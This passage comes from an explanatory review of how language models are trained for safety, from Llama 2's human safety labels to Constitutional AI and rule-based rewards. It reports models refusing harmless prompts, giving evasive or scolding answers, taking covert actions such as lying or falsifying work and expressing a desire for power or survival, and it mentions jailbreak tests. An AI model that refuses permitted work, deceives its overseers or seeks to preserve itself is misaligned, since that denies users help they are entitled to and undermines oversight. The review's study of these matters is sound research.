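| Cautious | 200 | 50 | 88.9 |
| Permissive | 160 | 0 | 88.9 |
| Refuses everything | 200 | 250 | 61.5 |

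The cautious and permissive models get the same score, although the cautious model refuses 50 harmless questions and the permissive model helps with 40 harmful ones. The model that refuses everything would also write no toxic text, so its overall safety score would be about 81, well above the score after training on Chatbot Arena votes.

Some measures don't count false refusals, including the one on which Google's raters judged 88% of answers from the model trained on AI labels harmless. Meta's human evaluation of Llama 2 did record unhelpfulness, on a five-point scale. A version of the open model Falcon broke the safety rules about as rarely as the 34B Llama 2 (both around 4% of the time), but its average rating was much lower. Touvron and colleagues found that Falcon typically wrote only a sentence or two, which gave it few chances to say anything unsafe or useful.

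### How many safety demonstrations a model needs

Meta began safety training with demonstrations, for which annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out an unsafe answer, then wrote the answer the model should give instead. Meta's guidelines were to deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks and add further information if possible. The team stopped after a few thousand examples and switched entirely to RLHF. By then the model had generalized from the demonstrations, and its safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's. Meta did not test the effect of adding more safety demonstrations, nor did it do so for its general demonstrations.

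In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on 20,000 general instructions and varied the number of added safety examples from 100 to 2,000. The questions in these examples came from an Anthropic red teaming dataset, in which hired workers had tried to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe answers, most of them refusals, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

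A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training set, made the models substantially safer without significantly lowering their scores on standard benchmarks. Adding more led the models to refuse safe prompts that looked unsafe, such as "How can I kill weeds?" The results were very similar across the three models.

The study measured harmfulness with a model trained to predict how harmful a red-teamer would rate a conversation, but the researchers acknowledge that it often scored helpfulness as harm. It would therefore tend to score a short refusal as less harmful than a careful, useful answer. A second measure, OpenAI's moderation tool, may be biased towards text written by an OpenAI model. As a check on both tools, two of the researchers compared answers without knowing which model had written them, but they used only 50 prompts from each of three test sets.

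Tülu 3 (2024) tested the opposite change, removing safety examples from the SFT data. There were about 111,000 of them, roughly 12% of the total. Without them, the 8B model's average on six safety tests dropped from 93.1 to 74.7, while its scores on all the other benchmarks stayed within two points. The safety demonstrations evidently taught a skill fairly separate from those the other benchmarks measure. The paper also reports that pairing unsafe prompts with similar but harmless ones helped prevent false refusals, which suggests that the variety of safety examples matters as well as their number.

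Removing a different part of the training data, real conversations between users and GPT-4, raised the safety average from 93.1 to 95.2. Ordinary chat data can therefore weaken refusals slightly without anyone intending it to.

These two experiments provide good evidence that safety demonstrations help, but little evidence that people need to write them. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe answers in one experiment, and language models wrote many of the safe answers in the other. People contributed some of the prompts and checked some of the answers. Only Meta's few thousand examples were fully human demonstrations, and Meta did not report results for a version of Llama 2 trained without them.

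### Safety scores after SFT

The gap between the base model and the SFT model that Ivison and colleagues used points the same way. They also tested other assistants built on the same base model, Llama 2 13B:

| Model | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 32.7 |
| Nous Hermes | 43.9 |
| Tülu 2 (SFT only) | 91.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 91.9 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 92.4 |

Llama 2 Chat, which was trained on Meta's safety demonstrations and human safety labels, scored only 0.1 points higher than a model trained on demonstrations alone. The low score of Nous Hermes shows that fine-tuning produces refusals only if the training examples contain them, whether or not the developer intended this. According to Bianchi and colleagues, models trained on ShareGPT, such as Vicuna, learn some of ChatGPT's refusals along with its other answers.

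The 59-point rise from the base model to Tülu 2 somewhat overstates the effect of the demonstrations, because the two kinds of model faced slightly different tasks. The researchers gave the base model only the ToxiGen text, but explicitly asked the assistants to complete it.

Most preference datasets then made almost no difference. Training on any dataset except the two releases of Chatbot Arena votes left the score between 89.5 and 93.1. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which people had labelled partly for harmlessness, and Nectar, which AI had labelled, each raised it by 1.3 points.

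The SFT model had little room to improve on ToxiGen, one of the two tests. Its average across both was 91.8, and its XSTest score, reported elsewhere in the paper, was 85.3. This implies that about 98% of its ToxiGen continuations were already free of toxicity.

The tests also lacked jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. A Llama 3 8B model trained on Tülu 2's demonstrations scored 92.8 on this pair of tests. A closely related model scored 70.7 on the six tests that the Tülu 3 team later used, several of which consist of jailbreaks. The small differences between preference datasets on the older tests are therefore weak evidence of how well their labels would have protected a model against jailbreaks.

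### Llama 2's human safety labels

After the demonstrations, Meta's annotators wrote more prompts designed to provoke unsafe behaviour and compared the model's answers to them. Their task was to choose the safest answer according to a set of guidelines. They also recorded which answers were unsafe, and the results show how few of the pairs set a safe answer against an unsafe one:

- In 18% of the pairs, the preferred answer was safe and the other was not.
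- In 47%, both answers were safe.
- In 35%, both were unsafe.

Meta discarded every pair in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed that people would also prefer the safer answer. Under this policy, the remaining data always favoured a safe answer over an unsafe one. Annotators' individual judgements therefore mattered mainly in the other 82% of pairs, where both answers were safe or both were unsafe.

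To measure the effect of safety RLHF, Touvron and colleagues compared two intermediate versions of the model, only one of which had adversarial prompts in its RLHF stage. That version got higher scores from the safety reward model, and far fewer of its answers scored near zero. Scores from the helpfulness reward model stayed about the same. The safety reward model had learned from the same labelling project that guided the training, so its scores show that the training met its aim, but an independent evaluation would be needed to show whether users were safer.

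The paper illustrates the change with a request for a scam email. The model writes the email "before safety RLHF" and refuses afterwards. But the first answer comes from an early SFT model and the second from the last RLHF version, so the example shows the effect of nearly the whole project rather than of safety RLHF alone.

### What happened when Meta added more safety data

A second experiment comes closer to an ablation. The team trained six models on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. As the amount of safety data increased, the average safety score rose markedly and the worst answers gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed level.

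The paper presents this as a test of the safety data used in the RLHF stage, but says that the team fine-tuned the base model for two epochs with the recipe from its section on supervised fine-tuning. Meta had collected only 27,540 human demonstrations in all, so most of the million examples must have been something else, perhaps answers that the model had written and a reward model had selected, though the paper does not specify this. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding safety examples, but does not isolate the effect of human preference labels.

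A more serious problem with the scoring is that the safety reward model gave high scores to some false refusals. In one prompt, the user asks the model to play a woman who calls pineapple on pizza an abomination, then invites her out for a slice. The model trained without safety data played along and scored 0.58 for safety and 0.84 for helpfulness. The model trained on all the safety data declined, objected to the word "abomination", and scored 0.70 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness. A question about the taste of "sex in a pan", a dessert, drew a warning against sexual activity with inanimate objects, which scored 0.92 for safety. Some of the rise in the average safety score could therefore reflect unnecessary caution.

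Touvron and colleagues also counted false refusals, using a classifier that they had trained to detect refusals. The count rose on both sets of harmless prompts as the amount of safety data grew:

| Test prompts | Lowest false refusal rate | Highest false refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary helpfulness prompts (about 16,000) | 0.006% (1 prompt) | 0.05% (8 prompts) |
| Harmless prompts written to look dangerous (210) | 15% | 27% |

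On the second set, the increase is about 25 more refusals, including a refusal to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet. The average helpfulness score could stay level because prompts like these are rare in ordinary use. The second row is more relevant to someone asking about bleach, medication or explosives for a demolition job.

The final Llama 2 models were further trained for safety with context distillation, which needed no new human labels. The model answers an adversarial prompt with an added instruction, such as to be a responsible assistant, and is then trained on that answer with the instruction removed. Applying this to ordinary prompts caused more false refusals. Even on adversarial prompts it sometimes made a good answer vaguer, so the team kept the new answer only if the safety reward model, which was trained on human labels, scored it higher than the original.

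Red teaming also contributed. More than 350 people tried to provoke the models during the project, and the team used their findings in later training. Successful attacks on the 7B model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour over several rounds, but the team introduced new prompts, new labels and other refinements together, so their separate effects are unknown.

### Why Anthropic's labels encouraged evasive answers

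Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic made an earlier, clearer comparison in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They collected separate human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained some models on the helpfulness labels alone and others on both sets. Red-teamers found the helpfulness-only models far easier to provoke into harmful responses. The models trained on both sets were much less harmful and still very helpful.

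In this work, Anthropic started from models trained through context distillation to behave as if they had a prompt describing a good assistant, then went straight to reinforcement learning without using human demonstrations. So human labels can teach a model to avoid harm without human-written examples. This is stronger evidence for the value of human safety labels than Meta's test of its safety data, because Anthropic compared models trained with and without the harmlessness labels and had people judge the results.

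How Anthropic gathered these labels had a side effect. Crowdworkers on the helpfulness task chose the better of two answers at each step of a conversation. Those on the red-teaming task tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful answer, which the model was then trained to avoid.

In the bleach example, a crowdworker asked which answer is more helpful will choose the useful one over the refusal. A crowdworker asked which is more harmful may also choose the useful answer, because it names combinations that produce poisonous gas, and the label will then favour the refusal. A refusal is almost never the more harmful answer. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one kind of label did much worse than chance at predicting the other. Training on a mixture solved much of this problem, and larger reward models were less sensitive to the exact proportions.

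The conversations in the red-teaming task also grew steadily worse, because each one continued from the more harmful answer. Bai and colleagues chose this procedure to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but they warn that it is probably "not ideal for teaching good behavior". The data contained many examples of what to avoid and relatively few of a thoughtful reply to a troubling request. Bianchi and colleagues had the same problem finding safety demonstrations in Anthropic's public datasets. The answers to malicious questions were often generic and contained no reasonable refusal, so they had GPT-3.5 write new answers.

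Anthropic's researchers later reported that crowdworkers had often rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and they designed their next method, Constitutional AI, partly to fix this. Crowdworkers' harmlessness ratings could not have exposed the problem, because the raters were the same kind of people who had rewarded evasion.

### Why Chatbot Arena votes lowered the safety score

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type whatever they like and vote without safety guidelines. Ivison and colleagues suggest that these voters generally prefer more toxic answers. Some may, but the combined safety score is not enough to confirm this.

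The score of 67.3 is an average, so the two test scores must add up to about 135. If the model's continuations were still 98% non-toxic, its XSTest score must have fallen from about 85 to 36. False refusals alone could not explain a score that low, because even a model that refuses every prompt scores 61.5. The model would have had to comply with most of the 200 unsafe requests. With no false refusals, a score of 36 means refusing only about 44 of them.

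If the XSTest score had instead stayed at 85, about half of the model's continuations would have had to be toxic, or 69% for the newer votes. In Meta's own version of ToxiGen, the Llama 2 13B base model produced toxic text 26% of the time. The prompts were different, but it would be surprising if training on tens of thousands of votes had made an assistant so much more toxic than its base model. Much of the fall is therefore likely due to a loss of refusals, perhaps along with some increase in toxicity.

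Voters could produce this result without preferring toxic text, because someone who asks a risky question usually wants an answer and will vote for the model that gives one. InstructGPT, trained on labels that prioritized helpfulness, also became more likely to follow harmful requests.

The prompts may explain a small part of the fall. When Ivison and colleagues trained on only the ShareGPT portion of UltraFeedback, the safety score fell by 4.3 points to 87.5, compared with a fall of 24.5 points for the Arena votes. The ShareGPT prompts also came from people chatting with an assistant, and there were about as many of them as in the 2023 Arena data, but GPT-4 supplied the labels. The prompts alone are therefore unlikely to be the main cause. The answers in the two datasets also differed, and this comparison does not separate their effect from that of the labels.

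The training algorithm had a larger effect. PPO on the same 2023 votes left the safety score at 79.4, a drop about half as large as DPO's. Part of the damage under DPO therefore came from the algorithm, but a developer who had tried only DPO would have blamed the votes.

Other human-labelled sets in the same study did not cause this harm. The model scored 92.5 after training on HelpSteer and 90.7 after training on AlpacaFarm's human labels. Chatbot Arena's result therefore reflects what its visitors asked and voted for, and doesn't apply to human labels in general.

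### Refusals after training on AI labels

AI labels can weaken refusals in the same way if nobody asks the judge about harm. None of the four ratings behind Tülu 3's preference data covered harmlessness. DPO on that data lowered the average of the six safety tests at both model sizes. The individual tests show where the losses occurred:

| Test | 8B, SFT | 8B, DPO | 70B, SFT | 70B, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
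| Average of six tests | 93.1 | 87.2 | 94.4 | 89.0 |
| Do-Anything-Now (jailbreaks) | 88.3 | 69.7 | 93.7 | 69.0 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 97.8 |
| XSTest (safe and unsafe prompts) | 90.4 | 92.4 | 91.1 | 94.9 |

The models became much easier to jailbreak but slightly better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones on XSTest, so an evaluation using only XSTest would have shown an improvement in safety. A judge that rewards following instructions may well have favored answers that complied with jailbreaks, although the team did not test this explanation.

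Not all newer models follow this pattern, since DPO slightly raised the safety scores of the 2025 Olmo 3 models. The tiny model that wrote the rejected answers was probably also worse at recognizing harmful requests, so the preferred answer would often have been the safer one without anyone judging the pairs.

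## Harmlessness trained from written rules instead of human labels

Tülu 3's judge had no instructions about harm. A developer can fill this gap by writing rules for what counts as harmful and having a language model apply them. Anthropic tried this in 2022 with a short list of principles, and OpenAI has since done it with detailed policies. Anthropic's first experiment and one that OpenAI published in 2024 also trained models on human safety labels, so they provide the most evidence about what such labels add.

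### Critique, revision and supervised training

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels on harm. They started with a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF on helpfulness labels alone, which would help with harmful requests too. Their list of 16 principles, the constitution, guided the rest of the training. The first stage turns the model's harmful answers into demonstrations:

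1. **Answer.** A user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the helpful model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack (the advice is made up).
2. **Critique.** A written instruction asks the same model to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. The model replies that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. **Revision.** A second instruction asks for a version without the harmful content. The new answer advises strongly against hacking and warns of legal trouble.
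4. **Repetition.** The model goes through four rounds of critique and revision, each under a principle drawn at random.
5. **Supervised training.** The researchers put the original question together with the revised answers and fine-tune a base model on these examples.

They did this for 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of them, and a language model wrote the rest. To keep the new model useful, the researchers also trained it on the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts written by people.

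The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate, and for large models, asking for a revision without a critique made no noticeable difference to harmlessness scores. Using more principles did not raise those scores, but it made the revisions more varied.

### AI comparisons and reinforcement learning

The second stage works like RLHF, except that a model makes the comparisons about harm. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to the wifi question. Suppose it refuses and explains why in answer A, but gives instructions in answer B. A separate base model reads both answers along with one of 16 principles for comparing them, such as choosing the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities it assigns to the two answers become a soft label, such as 0.9 for A.

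The researchers combined 182,831 of these AI-labelled comparisons with 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by people. They trained one reward model on the mixture and used it for reinforcement learning, starting from the fine-tuned model. Human-labelled comparisons still made up about 43% of the reward model's training data.

In another version, the labeller wrote out its reasoning before choosing. This made its labels nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6. A label of 0.99 pushes the reward model towards a score gap of 4.6 between the two answers, while a label of 0.6 pushes it towards a gap of only 0.4. Without the limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme answers. Too much training had the same effect, and some models scolded users or told them they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

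### How the constitutional models compared with RLHF

Crowdworkers talked with the models and chose between two replies at each step. The researchers converted 10,274 choices about helpfulness and 8,135 about harmlessness into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. If one model leads another by $d$ points, its expected win rate is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of comparisons. The models with 52 billion parameters ranked as follows on harmlessness, from best to worst:

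1. The constitutional models after reinforcement learning, with the version that reasons before labelling slightly ahead.
2. RLHF on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.
3. Supervised training on the revised answers alone.
4. RLHF on human helpfulness labels alone.

The RLHF model trained only for helpfulness was more helpful than the one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the model trained only on revisions was less helpful than either. Reinforcement learning made the constitutional models much more harmless without making them much less helpful. At any given level of helpfulness, they were less harmful than the RLHF models.

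### Why the result does not show that AI labels are better

The evaluation gave the constitutional models an advantage. The RLHF model had learned from human harmlessness labels that Anthropic collected for an earlier project, under different instructions, and those labels often rewarded evasive answers. For the new evaluation, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. These crowdworkers were from Surge AI, while the earlier labels came from workers on Upwork and Mechanical Turk.

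The RLHF model's harmlessness Elo score fell late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect this was because it became more evasive. But it kept becoming less harmful on another measure, a harmfulness score from 0 to 4 given by a model trained on red-teamers' ratings. The human labels had evidently taught the RLHF model to avoid harm, but not to explain itself when it did so.

The constitutional models also began reinforcement learning after supervised training on revised answers, while the RLHF models began it as base models, so some of the lead may come from that supervised training. Another difference is that the AI labels were comparisons of answers from the model about to be trained, whereas the human labels were comparisons of answers from older models. The researchers did keep the reinforcement learning prompts and settings the same.

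The experiment is good evidence that a developer can make an assistant harmless without human labels on harm, but weak evidence that AI labels are better than human ones. In a fairer test, crowdworkers would label the same pairs under the new instruction, and both runs would start from the same fine-tuned model. Google came closer to this when it replaced human labels with AI labels, and the AI labels again did better on harmlessness, but Google did not count false refusals.

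The constitutional models still relied on human preferences about helpfulness. People supplied all of those labels, and the model that wrote and revised the demonstrations had been trained on labels of the same kind.

### How little the rules need to specify

Anthropic's first constitution named particular harms, such as racism and illegal advice. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) replaced it with nine versions of the principle that the assistant should do what is best for humanity. A base model used these to label 97,706 pairs of answers to questions about whether an AI should, for example, seek power or protect itself from shutdown.

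The team then compared three runs that started from the same 175-billion-parameter model, which Anthropic had partly trained with RLHF for helpfulness. All three used the same prompts for reinforcement learning.

| Principles used for AI labels | Human helpfulness comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best for humanity | None | Became evasive and less helpful after about 250 steps |
| Best for humanity | 97,706 | As helpful as the standard run and nearly as harmless |
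| Standard constitution | 97,706 | Standard run |

The model from the second run did almost as well as the one from the third, even though none of its labels directly covered ordinary harmful requests, such as the one about the neighbour's wifi. It was also much less likely to express a desire for power or survival. A large model can evidently learn a lot about harm from a very general instruction.

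The first two runs test the removal of human labels unusually directly, and the labels that mattered were about helpfulness. Without them, the model began telling users to consult human experts instead of answering. This may show only that training needs some signal for helpfulness, because Kundu and colleagues did not try replacing the human helpfulness labels with AI ones. The second run also had twice as many comparisons as the first and used hard AI labels instead of soft ones.

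As in the earlier Anthropic study, the ranking depended on the measure. The first run's model scored as the least harmful of the three on the 0-to-4 scale, which does not penalize evasiveness. The team had told crowdworkers to mark down evasive answers, and they rated the model worse as training continued.

None of these three runs used human harmlessness labels. The team compared such labels with the general principles only by testing reward models on 500 pairs of answers where four crowdworkers had agreed which answer was more harmful. The reward model trained on the general principles predicted the crowdworkers' choices more accurately than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, even though the test measured agreement with people. However, a better reward model does not always produce a better assistant.

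With general principles, the 175-billion-parameter reward model reliably identified statements about power and survival, but the 52-billion one did not. Even the larger model penalized an AI's claims to its own identity only about 60% of the time, barely better than chance. Principles written for that trait did better. Kundu and colleagues warn that a general principle leaves the model to decide what is good for humanity, and that the model's interpretation will depend on the culture and language of its training data.

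### Detailed rules as part of the reward

OpenAI took the opposite approach and made the rules more specific. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, divided a safety policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user". A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. During reinforcement learning, the total reward is

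$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) + \sum_i w_i f_i(x,y)$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the score from a reward model trained on human helpfulness labels, $f_i$ is mostly the grader's probability for statement $i$, and $w_i$ is that statement's weight. The researchers fit the weights on answers that a model wrote to be good or bad in particular ways, using the loss

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R(x,y_l) - R(x,y_w)\big)$$

where the written policy determines which answer is better, $y_w$, and which is worse, $y_l$. The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point.

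Suppose the helpfulness reward model scores the answer recommending VeryEasyHack at 2.0 and a polite refusal at 0.5. Without the rules, the loss is 2.5. The grader assigns the refusal a 0.98 probability of being a refusal and the harmful answer 0.02. Adding these probabilities with a weight of 3 brings the totals to 3.44 for the refusal and 2.06 for the harmful answer, so the refusal leads by 1.38 points and the loss is zero. For a harmless request, such as the question about bleach, refusals rank below useful answers under the policy, so the fitted weights penalize refusing.

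The method needed few human safety labels. The researchers labelled 518 answers themselves and used them to refine the grader's instructions. The largest grader then judged 94% of the statements correctly, compared with 44% for the smallest. Assistants trained with small graders tended to refuse too often.

### Rules against human safety labels

For the human-label run, OpenAI used annotators who had worked with similar policies for months. They rated four answers to each of the same safety prompts from 1 to 7 and chose or wrote an ideal answer. OpenAI trained both the SFT model and the reward model on this data. A third run used only helpfulness training.

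The table gives results for the largest models, which were comparable in size to GPT-4. For the first two columns of scores, members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them. For the last two, an automatic grader scored answers to separate sets of harmful and harmless prompts.

| Safety training | No disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | Safe answers to 790 harmful prompts | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
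|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% | 99.5% |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 99.5% |

Mu and colleagues emphasize an F1 score that combines the first two columns. It is 97.1 for the rules, 91.7 for the human labels and 95.8 for the model without safety training. This score measures little about how models handle harmful requests, as shown by the model without safety training beating the one trained on human safety labels. Of the 353 prompts used to compute it, 283 were harmless, and answers to harmless prompts rarely contain disallowed content.

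The model trained on human labels was safer on the harmful prompts, giving disallowed content 0.2% of the time, compared with 4% for the rule-trained model. When measured with two other classifiers, the gap was smaller, but the rule-trained model still gave disallowed content about four times as often. It also made far fewer false refusals, so which model is better depends on whether a missed refusal does more damage than an unnecessary one.

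The false refusals may not reflect poor judgement by the annotators. The first model trained on their labels refused every harmless request in the test, which Mu and colleagues traced to the answers the annotators had to rate. Only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among the badly rated answers, so the reward model's training data contained about three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. The researchers then replaced an answer to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50 and retrained the model, and the table shows this retrained version. An AI labeller rating the original answers would probably have caused the same problem.

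Some annotators made choices that the policy's writers had not intended. For requests about self-harm, they favoured answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not help people in other countries. Changing a written rule fixes such a mistake faster than collecting new labels does.

The comparison also changed how feedback reached the assistant. The human ratings trained a reward model, while a grader used the rules to score each new answer directly. Google found that direct scoring by a language model beat training a reward model on the same model's labels, so part of the advantage may come from skipping the reward model. Training a reward model on the grader's choices among the annotators' answers would have separated this effect from the effect of the rules.

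The team also trained medium-sized models using only 518 answers from the full human-labelled set, the same number that the rules had required. The comparison with the rules is only approximate, because the researchers, not the annotators, had labelled the 518 answers behind the rules.

| Safety training, medium-sized model | No disallowed content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 95.6% |
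| 518 human-labelled answers | 94.9% | 71.5% |
| All human labels | 99.3% | 75.3% |
| Written rules | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Human labels and written rules | 96.2% | 91.7% |

A few hundred human labels produced most of the safety gain and most of the refusals of harmless requests. When the rules were added to the reward model trained on all the human labels, the share of harmless requests answered rose 16 points and safety fell 3 points. Human labels and written rules can therefore work together, but the combination was not clearly better than the rules alone.

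The SFT stage also used the rules, taking as demonstrations the model-written answers that best fit the policy. Training on those demonstrations without the rules in the reward improved safety only moderately. When the rules stayed in the reward but the demonstrations were left out, training worked well for safety but increased false refusals.

### Teaching a model the text of the policy

In the methods above, the assistant learns from labels or scores based on the rules and never reads the rules during training. OpenAI changed this for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before answering. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage procedure.

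It starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful without any safety data. In the supervised stage, the researchers give this model a prompt and the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy, and have it reason about the policy before answering. A judge model that can also read the policy removes poor examples. The researchers then delete the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and the answer. When asked the wifi question, the trained model has to recall the rule against helping with crime and apply it without seeing the policy. In the second stage, the judge model scores new answers against the policy, and the scores serve as the reward for reinforcement learning.

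Guan and colleagues at OpenAI report that, in their ablations, the supervised stage gave the model a strong starting point for reasoning about safety and reinforcement learning then refined it. Demonstrations alone were also not enough in Mu and colleagues' experiment. Both of Guan and colleagues' stages use model-generated data, so comparing them doesn't show how well human safety labels would have worked.

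OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) reports that o1, which was trained on written safety policies, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless prompts. But o1 also reasons at length before answering and GPT-4o does not, so the result cannot be attributed to the policies alone. OpenAI did not report a version of o1 trained on human safety labels for comparison. People wrote the policies, but no person wrote or labelled the answers used for safety training. Guan and colleagues argue that avoiding human labelling will matter more as models improve, because fewer people will be qualified to label their answers, and that human expertise should be kept for evaluation.

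### Changing the policy instead of the labeller

The clearest newer ablation is in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), which compares two written approaches to safety. The paper addresses a weakness of training models either to comply or to refuse. When asked how to ignite a firework compound from a distance, OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details if the request sounded like an engineering exercise, but refused if slightly different wording made the same request sound more suspicious.

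The new method judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. Its reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ measures helpfulness and $s$ measures compliance with the policy, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a detailed answer to the firework question has a helpfulness of 0.9 but a safety score of 0. Its reward is 0. A bare refusal with scores of 0.1 and 1 earns 0.1, while an answer that explains general precautions and points to professional standards might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to look for something useful that it can safely say.

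Yuan and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data. One learned to either comply or refuse, and the other was trained with the new method. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained with the new method gave safer answers when a request could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe answers otherwise. It was also more helpful, and its mistakes were less severe.

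This is good evidence that the content of a written policy strongly affects both safety and usefulness. The experiment had no run with human safety labels, so it does not show whether annotators given the new policy would have taught the same behaviour. A reasoning model did the main grading, though human reviewers also evaluated the models.

### Reasoning models trained on written specifications

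*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* also applied OpenAI's method to other kinds of misbehaviour, training o3 and o4-mini on a written specification against covert actions such as lying, falsifying work or hiding rule violations. The training tasks were synthetic, and the tests included 26 kinds of situation unlike those in training. Covert actions fell sharply but did not disappear. Part of the improvement probably came from the models recognizing that they were being tested, and later training on other abilities weakened the improvement. The experiment measured what the specification added to these models but did not compare it with training on human labels.

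Training a model on a specification, through demonstrations of safe reasoning, may not remove all the behaviour it learned earlier. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the base model, and uses this attribution to make answers safer as the model generates them.

Reinforcement learning may help with this, since it trains the model on its own answers. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compares it with supervised safety training for reasoning models and favours reinforcement learning for both safety and reasoning. This comparison does not test human labels against written rules.

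## Where human labels still add information

Written rules and AI labels can replace human labels in much of an assistant's training, but the evidence supports three separate reasons to keep human labels. People may label pairs of responses more accurately than a model does. Their labels may contain information that a model's labels lack, such as how much people differ in what they want. And developers may need only a small number of human labels to correct a large number of AI labels.

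### Choosing which pairs people should label

Google and others found that simple mixtures of human and AI labels rarely beat the better source alone. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, instead chose which pairs people should label. They used MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs labelled by both people and a language model. They trained reward models on different mixtures of human and AI labels, then trained another model to predict a reward model's score from the mixture it was trained on. Their router uses these predictions to select the pairs that get a human label.

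Reward models trained on the router's mixtures scored 7–13% higher on RewardBench, a test of reward models, than those trained on only human or only AI labels. When the reward models picked the best of several answers on other benchmarks, the advantage was 2–3%. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to the benefit of mixing labels, because the router chose mixtures for their predicted score on a benchmark. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. People therefore seem to label some pairs better than models do, and models seem to label others better, but this doesn't show that people are more accurate overall.

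*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a router that uses an AI assistant by default, because the assistant outperforms people without specialist knowledge on most items in the paper's benchmark. The router sends an item to a person only if the item matches one of a few patterns on which people with internet access clearly do better.

### Human checking in Skywork-Reward-V2

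Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used human labels to guide AI labelling on a much larger scale. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and repeated the following steps eight times on a small part of them:

1. Annotators label some pairs under strict instructions. They may use search engines and AI assistants, but must make the final decision themselves.
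2. The team tests a reward model on these pairs to find the ones it gets wrong or is unsure about.
3. For each such pair, the team retrieves similar pairs that nobody has checked. If the reward model gives the human choice a probability $p$ of winning, the number retrieved is 8 when $p$ is 0.5 or less, and $8(1-p)$, rounded up, otherwise.
4. Several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in their prompt as examples.

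Suppose an annotator prefers a useful answer about bleach to a refusal. If the reward model gives the useful answer a 75% chance of being preferred, the team retrieves two similar pairs. If the reward model scores the refusal higher, the team retrieves eight.

The first stage, which involved human work, produced about a million preference pairs. Reward models and language models then checked the rest without further human work, bringing the final set to 26 million pairs. An 8B reward model trained on this set averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open reward model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Volume alone does not explain the result, because adding 12 million unchecked pairs in an earlier version of the project did not improve on the starting reward model.

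The team ran its ablations on the first of the eight rounds. The reward model's average score rose by 0.1 points when language models alone filtered the added pairs, and by 2.3 points when humans checked them. Including similar human-labelled pairs in the language models' prompt added 0.9 points over AI labelling without them. This is direct evidence that some human labels can improve a larger number of AI labels.

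A further test varied the help that annotators received:

| What annotators had to work with | Average score |
|---|---|
| No added labels (starting reward model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, plus notes and guidelines written by a language model | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, including search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

Unaided annotators added only 0.4 points. This gain could be chance, because each group of annotators labeled a different subset of pairs, and reward models trained on those subsets before the test differed by up to 0.6 points. Most of the benefit came when people could look up facts, run code through an AI assistant and follow guidelines for the specific pair. The experiment did not test language models using the same tools without a person making the final decision. It is therefore good evidence that careful checking makes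 labels more accurate, but weaker evidence that a person has to do the checking. These ablations also scored reward models, not finished assistants.

### Specialist and multilingual annotators

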